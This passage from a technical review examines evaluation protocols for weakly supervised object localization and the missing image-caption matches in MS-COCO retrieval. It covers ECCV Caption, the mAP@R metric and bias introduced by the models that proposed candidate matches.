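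The search also favored simple methods, because 30 random trials cover CAM's two settings far more thoroughly than SPG's eight. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues, 2024) used a wider search, with 180 combinations of the shared settings, multiplied by the options specific to each method. With ResNet-50 on CUB, Hide-and-Seek, ACoL and ADL reached a MaxBoxAcc of 75% to 76%, compared with 70.4% for CAM. On ImageNet, however, ADL was only 1.2 points ahead of CAM, and the other two were slightly behind. Some of the early methods may therefore have helped with birds, but there is still little sign of a general improvement.

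Murtaza and colleagues mainly object that the protocol remains unrealistic. It uses true boxes to select the model, and MaxBoxAcc uses the test labels to choose the best threshold. They measured how much CAM depends on these boxes and labels. The table gives CAM's MaxBoxAcc with ResNet-50.

| Labels used to select the model | Source of the threshold | CUB | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| True boxes | Test images | 70.4 | 64.1 |
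| True boxes | Tuning images | 69.2 | 63.9 |
| Boxes from CLIP | Tuning images | 68.0 | 63.9 |
| Boxes from Selective Search | Tuning images | 22.8 | 45.9 |
| Class labels only | Each map by itself | 29.4 | 46.8 |

Choosing the threshold on the test images inflates CAM's score by only about a point. Removing location labels altogether does far more harm. Murtaza and colleagues propose machine-made boxes as a substitute, and those from CLIP, a model trained on image-text pairs from the internet, work almost as well as true ones. Boxes from Selective Search, an older algorithm that needs no training, fail mainly because they give a bad threshold. The model selected using these boxes scores 61.2 on CUB when the threshold is chosen on the test images instead.

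CLIP's substitute boxes had an IoU of 68.8% with the true boxes on CUB's tuning images, while CAM's boxes had an IoU of 56.7% on the test images. If CLIP already locates the birds better than CAM does, it's unclear why anyone would use it only to tune CAM. The few-label baseline raises the same question.

### Later methods

An outside group, Cole, Wilber and colleagues (2022), repeated the comparison in *On Label Granularity and Object Localization*. They built a benchmark of 500 animal species and checked its boxes by hand. CAM scored 60.2 on MaxBoxAccV2, and the best of the same five successors scored 60.7. The few-label baseline reached 78.6, and a standard object detector trained on the same few boxes reached 83.6. Training CAM on broader classes than species raised its score by up to 5.1 points, far more than switching to any of the successors did. CAM's boxes also tended to be larger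 than the animals, which counts against the successors' aim of making its maps spread further.

Clear gains came with vision transformers. In Murtaza and colleagues' tests with true boxes, TS-CAM (2021) and SAT (2023) scored 89.5 and 91.3 on CUB, about 20 points above CAM. Their leads on ImageNet were 2.7 and 6.1 points. These models use a different network from CAM's ResNet-50, so the gains don't come from the localization method alone. Published figures still need checking, because SCM, another transformer method, has a reported score of 68.8 on ImageNet but reached only 61.8 in these tests, below CAM.

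The best recent results are higher still. *TriLite* (Sabaghi and Oramas, 2026) adds a small localization module to DINOv2, a transformer trained on 142 million images without labels. TriLite finds the object in 98.5% of CUB images and 77.9% of ImageNet images at an IoU of 0.5. The paper lists CAM at 55.1% and 59.0%, but CAM reached 73.2% and 64.2% with ResNet-50 under the 2020 protocol. TriLite's lead is therefore smaller than in the paper's table, though still large.

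Much of that lead probably comes from the pretrained network. TokenCut uses features from an earlier model in the DINO family and, without any training on the target dataset, finds 91.1% of the birds and 66.8% of the ImageNet objects. This fits the ill-posedness argument, because such features contain information, missing from class labels, about which patches belong together.

Researchers have adopted the protocol widely but unevenly. Sabaghi and Oramas write that nearly all later studies use its benchmark datasets, but that many recent methods skip OpenImages, the hardest of the three. Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2025), in *TeD-Loc*, follow its data splits and training lengths but test only on CUB and ImageNet. *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (2026) uses the original evaluation code and MaxBoxAccV2. *Pro2SAM* (2025) uses the name MaxBoxAccV2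 for scores at stricter IoU cut-offs of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and *Region-CAM* (2025) still reports top-1 localization. Not every new method shows a large gain. With VGG, the changes to CAM in *Beyond Softmax* (2025) add 0.25 points on ImageNet's MaxBoxAccV2 and 1.94 on OpenImages' PxAP.

Research on explaining classifiers' decisions also uses these measures. In *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization*, Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) use MaxBoxAccV2 to test whether explanation maps fall on the right object. They choose their settings on validation images, not the test set. Training with boxes raised their score on CUB from 58.4 to 71.5, but it also means the method is no longer WSOL.

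The few-label baseline has had less influence. Sabaghi and Oramas don't include it in their comparisons. TriLite scores well above the 2020 baseline on ImageNet and slightly above it on CUB. On OpenImages, however, it scores 73.3 on PxAP, while Cole and colleagues got 75.2 from an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on 2,500 masks. A fair test would also train the few-label model on DINOv2's features, which TriLite uses.

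## Adding the missing matches to MS-COCO caption retrieval

MS-COCO pairs the caption "A man that is standing up and has a tennis racquet" with only one of the many test photographs it fits. Chun and colleagues set out to find such missing matches (false negatives), add them to the dataset's labels and replace Recall@1 (R@1) with a metric that uses them.

### Finding the matches

The test set contains 125 million possible image-caption pairs, far too many for people to check. Chun and colleagues therefore sampled 1,333 captions and 1,261 images as queries. For each query, five models searched the whole test set, and each returned its five best candidates. Three of these machine annotators (PVSE, VSRN and PCME) had been trained to match images with text using only COCO captions, while ViLT and CLIP had been trained on much larger collections.

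The researchers then had 970 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, judge 43,200 pairs in batches of 20. Each batch included one recorded match and one random pair as a check on the worker. Workers could answer "100% yes", "partially yes", "mostly no" or "100% no", and both kinds of yes counted as a match. The researchers threw out a few unusable captions, such as "I am unable to see an image above", and merged the result with CxC, an earlier set of human judgments, to create the new test, ECCV Caption.

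| Source of the matches | Images matching the 1,332 remaining captions | Captions matching the 1,261 images |
|---|---|---|
| Original MS-COCO | 1,332 | 6,305 |
| CxC | 1,895 | 8,906 |
| Workers' judgments | 10,814 | 16,990 |
| ECCV Caption | 11,279 | 22,550 |

In ECCV Caption, a caption has 8.5 matching images on average, 8.47 times as many as in the original MS-COCO. An image has 17.9 matching captions on average, 3.58 times as many.

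Chun and colleagues also measured recall, the share of worker-confirmed matches that were already in the original data. It was 21.1% for image queries and 13.8% for caption queries. The totals in the table give different shares, 28% and 12%, because recall is averaged over queries and leaves out recorded matches that none of the five models proposed.

About half of all the yes answers were "partially yes". When workers explained what was wrong with a caption, they most often chose quantity or color. ECCV Caption counts these partial answers as matches, so it accepts some inaccurate pairs, such as "Two men of some sort on a tennis court" for a picture of one man. Chun and colleagues reply that such pairs are still "plausible" and that a good model should rank them above random ones. That is reasonable, but the test gives a partial match the same credit as a full one, so it can't reward a model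 for telling one man from two.

### Two earlier repairs

*Crisscrossed Captions* (CxC), by Parekh, Baldridge and colleagues at Google Research (2020), collected human similarity judgments for 267,095 pairs, each made up of an image and a caption, two images, or two captions. It chose candidate pairs mainly by comparing texts, so it missed many images that fit a caption. Measured against the workers' judgments, about 95% of CxC's matches are correct, but its recall is only 23.0% for image queries and 16.1% for caption queries.

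Chun and Oh, with other colleagues, had earlier tried an approach that needed no new labels in *Probabilistic Embeddings for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2021). The paper introduced PCME, a model that represents each image or caption as a probability distribution instead of a single point, to allow for several fitting answers. To test it, they used COCO's existing labels for 80 kinds of object. Two images were a "plausible match" if they contained the same kinds of object, or differed in at most one or two, and each image then also matched the other's captions. A photo of a man serving in tennis would match one of a woman posing with a racket and a ball, since both contain a person, a racket and a ball.

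In its strictest form, this rule finds 56.5% of the confirmed matches for image queries and 61.8% for caption queries, far more than CxC does, but only 65.3% and 56.6% of the matches it produces, respectively, are correct. *Uncertainty-based Cross-Modal Retrieval with Probabilistic Representations* (2022), an outside comparison, also found that PCME's advantage over ordinary models was weaker when human judgments replaced the object labels.

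### Scoring the whole ranking

With several matches per query, Chun and colleagues could use mAP@R, which Musgrave and colleagues had proposed for metric learning. For a query with $R$ recorded matches, it examines the first $R$ items in the model's ranking:

$$\text{AP@}R=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R}P(i)\,m(i).$$

Here $m(i)$ is 1 if item $i$ is a match and 0 otherwise, and $P(i)$ is the share of matches among the first $i$ items. The average over all queries is mAP@R. If $R$ is 1, as it is for every caption in the original data, the score equals R@1.

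Suppose a caption has eight matching images. If only the first item in the ranking is wrong, the score is

$$\tfrac{1}{8}\left(0+\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{2}{3}+\dots+\tfrac{7}{8}\right)=66.0\%.$$

If only the first item is right, the score is 1/8, or 12.5%. R@1 puts these two rankings in the opposite order. The paper compares five such cases.

| First eight items | R@1 | R@5 | mAP@R |
|---|---|---|---|
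| A: only the first is wrong | 0 | 100 | 66.0 |
| B: only the first is right | 100 | 100 | 12.5 |
| C: the first five are wrong, the rest right | 0 | 0 | 10.3 |
| D: only the fifth is right | 0 | 100 | 2.5 |
| E: all are wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To find out which metric better matches human preferences, Chun and colleagues showed participants pairs of these rankings for 40 captions and collected 3,200 preferences. They converted these into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which a ranking with score $p$ beats one with score $q$ in a fraction $p/(p+q)$ of comparisons. The reported scores are 70.85 for A, 13.15 for B, 10.66 for C, 4.89 for D and 0.44 for E, which is the same order that mAP@R gives.

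The raw counts in the paper's appendix contradict that order. As labelled, they show that people preferred C to A by 254 to 66 and C to B by 299 to 21, even though C starts with five wrong images. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the counts produces the five published scores, but assigns them to C, D, A, B and E, in that order.

The labels on the counts are probably wrong. For captions with only five matches, ranking C contains no correct image, so the researchers counted it as E. C should therefore appear in fewer comparisons than the others, but in the table D does. If the row labeled D is really C, and the clear winner is really A, then people preferred C to B, which differs from the order mAP@R gives.

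On any of these readings, at least 72% of the answers favor A over B. That is good evidence against R@1, which gives A zero and B a perfect score, but it doesn't support the claim that mAP@R is "exactly aligned" with human preference.

### A different order of models

Chun and colleagues then scored 25 existing models on the old and new tests. The table shows seven of them, with each score averaged over the two search directions. COCO 1K R@1 is the usual score on groups of 1,000 test images.

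| Model | COCO 1K R@1 | ECCV R@1 | ECCV mAP@R |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 86.1 | 91.0 | 40.5 |
| VinVL | 82.4 | 87.8 | 40.8 |
| VSE∞ (best version) | 78.3 | 86.4 | 42.4 |
| VSRN | 69.5 | 81.5 | 42.3 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 64.8 | 72.2 | 28.0 |
| PCME (retrained) | 62.7 | 78.7 | 41.7 |
| PCME (original) | 61.7 | 74.8 | 37.1 |

The largest version of CLIP tested, ViT-L/14, beats the original PCME by 3.1 points on COCO but trails it by 9.1 on mAP@R. The paper's text gives the COCO scores as 55.4 and 40.1, but these come from two different tests. Besides the choice of score, another possible reason for the reversal is that CLIP wasn't trained on COCO captions. Such training raised VinVL's mAP@R from 22.2 to 40.8.

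Over all 25 models, Kendall's tau between COCO 1K R@1 and ECCV mAP@R is 0.47, which means that about 80 of the 300 pairs of models change order, ignoring ties. The new labels account for only part of this, because tau is 0.72 when both datasets are scored with R@1. With the smaller repair in CxC, the R@1 ranking of the models is identical to the one on the full COCO test set.

The new score also affects conclusions about training methods. Many retrieval models are trained to push each query away from the most similar item that isn't a recorded match. In COCO, that item is often a false negative. One version of PVSE had a COCO 1K R@1 of 60.6 when trained this way and 59.9 with a milder method. On mAP@R, the milder method did better, 36.6 to 35.8. The differences are small, but they are in the direction expected if the harsher method trains models to reject correct matches.

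### Bias from the machine annotators

Workers judged only candidates the five models proposed. To measure the effect, Chun and colleagues built a separate version of the test from each model's candidates and scored all five models on it, counting "partially yes" as half a point. On R@1 with caption queries, each model scored highest on the version built from its own candidates, except that ViLT tied with CLIP on CLIP's version.

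| Model | R@1 on PVSE's version | R@1 with all five annotators | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVSE | 76.5 | 76.6 | 0.1 |
| VSRN | 68.0 | 80.1 | 12.1 |
| PCME | 67.7 | 77.4 | 9.7 |
| ViLT | 59.5 | 72.4 | 12.9 |
| CLIP | 51.7 | 64.3 | 12.6 |

The average difference, 47.4 / 5 = 9.5 points, is the paper's measure of PVSE's bias. PVSE loses almost nothing, while the other four models lose 11.8 points on average. PVSE appears to be the best model by 8.5 points when it is the only annotator, but falls behind both VSRN and PCME when all five models are annotators.

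Chun and colleagues show convincingly that this bias shrinks as the number of annotators grows, and using several is clearly better than using one. They also argue that five varied models are enough to mitigate it. But they measure bias as distance from the five-model version, so the measured bias is zero by definition with five annotators, even if all five missed some matches.

Many matches are probably still missing, because the models proposed only their top five candidates and workers accepted between 61% and 69% of those ranked fifth, depending on the model. A newer model that finds one of the missing matches is still marked wrong. BLIP, the best of the 25 models on both versions of R@1, is only sixth on mAP@R. Two of the top three on mAP@R, VSRN and the retrained PCME, were among the models that proposed candidates.

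The researchers also argue in their defense that only three of the five annotators (PVSE, PCME and VSRN) rank higher on mAP@R than on COCO R@1, so proposing candidates didn't guarantee a better rank. But those three also rank images the most similarly, with a tau of 0.26 to 0.43 between their rankings, while CLIP's ranking has a tau of at most 0.12 with any other annotator's.

This similarity could matter because mAP@R usually includes items ranked below fifth. At those ranks, an annotator's choice counts as correct only if another annotator proposed it or it was already in COCO or CxC. Three similar models can propose matches that the others rank below fifth, an advantage CLIP lacks. That wouldn't explain all of CLIP's deficit, since the CLIP version used as an annotator also trails the retrained PCME on ECCV R@1, by 67.1 to 78.7. A direct test would have people judge the top results of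 models that proposed no candidates.

Chun, writing with Russakovsky, has since conceded that this kind of annotation still leaves false negatives if the candidates omit valid matches, and that its scalability is "not promising".

### Checks by other groups

Stone, Soltau and colleagues at Google DeepMind found the same fault while testing a new model in *Learning Visual Composition through Improved Semantic Guidance* (2024). The model had gained less on COCO than they expected, so they took 500 captions for which its top-ranked image was counted as wrong and showed each image to three people. The majority accepted 70.2% of the images. The model's official R@1 was 56.3%, so if the sample is typical, its top-ranked image was acceptable for about 87% of captions.

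Beňová, Gregor and Šimko (2026), in *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve*, avoided the problem of unproposed matches by labeling the top ten results of every model they tested. On COCO, OpenAI's o3 labeled the results for 100 captions and 100 images. By o3's labels, the first result was correct for 40% to 93% of queries, depending on the model and direction, compared with 22% to 69% by the recorded labels. On another dataset, o3 agreed with individual annotators slightly less than they agreed with one another, so its labels are a fair but imperfect substitute for human ones.

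The order of the six models hardly changed, with only one pair of neighbors swapping places in each search direction. This is weak evidence because there were so few models and queries, but it fits ECCV Caption's finding that R@1 ranks models in much the same way before and after the missing matches are added. Most of the reordering came from mAP@R, the score that missing candidates affect most.

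But similar captions are not always interchangeable, so human checks are necessary. In *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing*, Weng, Martin and colleagues (2026) gave every COCO image in their test the caption of a similar image. Two annotators judged a sample, and both rejected an estimated 61% of the new pairs. The new captions weren't the best a model could find, so this result doesn't contradict the higher acceptance rates in the other studies.

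### Who uses the new test

Chun's later paper, *Improved Probabilistic Image-Text Representations* (2023), uses ECCV mAP@R as a main score for PCME++, a successor to PCME, and warns that R@1 on COCO and CxC can mislead. As Chun and Russakovsky report the results, a larger network cut the mAP@R of a conventional training method from 40.0 to 20.2 but raised that of PCME++ from 40.1 to 42.1.

Some outside groups have used both the labels and the score. *Ambiguity-Aware and High-Order Relation Learning for Multi-Grained Image-Text Matching* (2025) reports mAP@R alongside the usual recall scores. *TowerBridge* (2026), which adjusts existing CLIP models, reports in an appendix that mAP@R, averaged over 21 models, rose from 38.1 to 40.7 for caption queries and from 27.3 to 29.0 for image queries.

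Other work uses the ECCV Caption labels without making mAP@R a main result. *Whispers from the Neighbors* (Vo, Shoer and Penamakuri, 2026) improves image search by also comparing the query with other captions of each image. Its main metric is R@1, which rose by 4.9 to 12.0 points on COCO for six models. With the ECCV Caption labels, the gain was 3.1 to 11.5 points, so the paper's conclusion holds.

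Another approach is to change the images and captions. *Rethinking Benchmarks for Cross-modal Image-text Retrieval* (2023) enlarges COCO's pool of test images from 5,000 to 31,244 and adds details to the captions so that each describes its image more precisely. It still uses recall scores. Stone and colleagues similarly used DOCCI, a dataset whose descriptions average 136 words, and their model reached an R@1 of 94.5% on it. More detail should mean that fewer images fit each caption, though a larger pool can add new matches.

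Many papers still report recall only on the original labels. *SigLIP 2* (2025), which presents a widely used family of image-text models from Google, gives only R@1 in its main retrieval results. *What Makes Synthetic Hard Negatives Work in Vision-Language Pretraining?* (2026) gives R@1, R@5 and R@10. It is about training with wrong captions that are deliberately similar to the correct ones, where it is especially important to distinguish a wrong caption from an unrecorded match.
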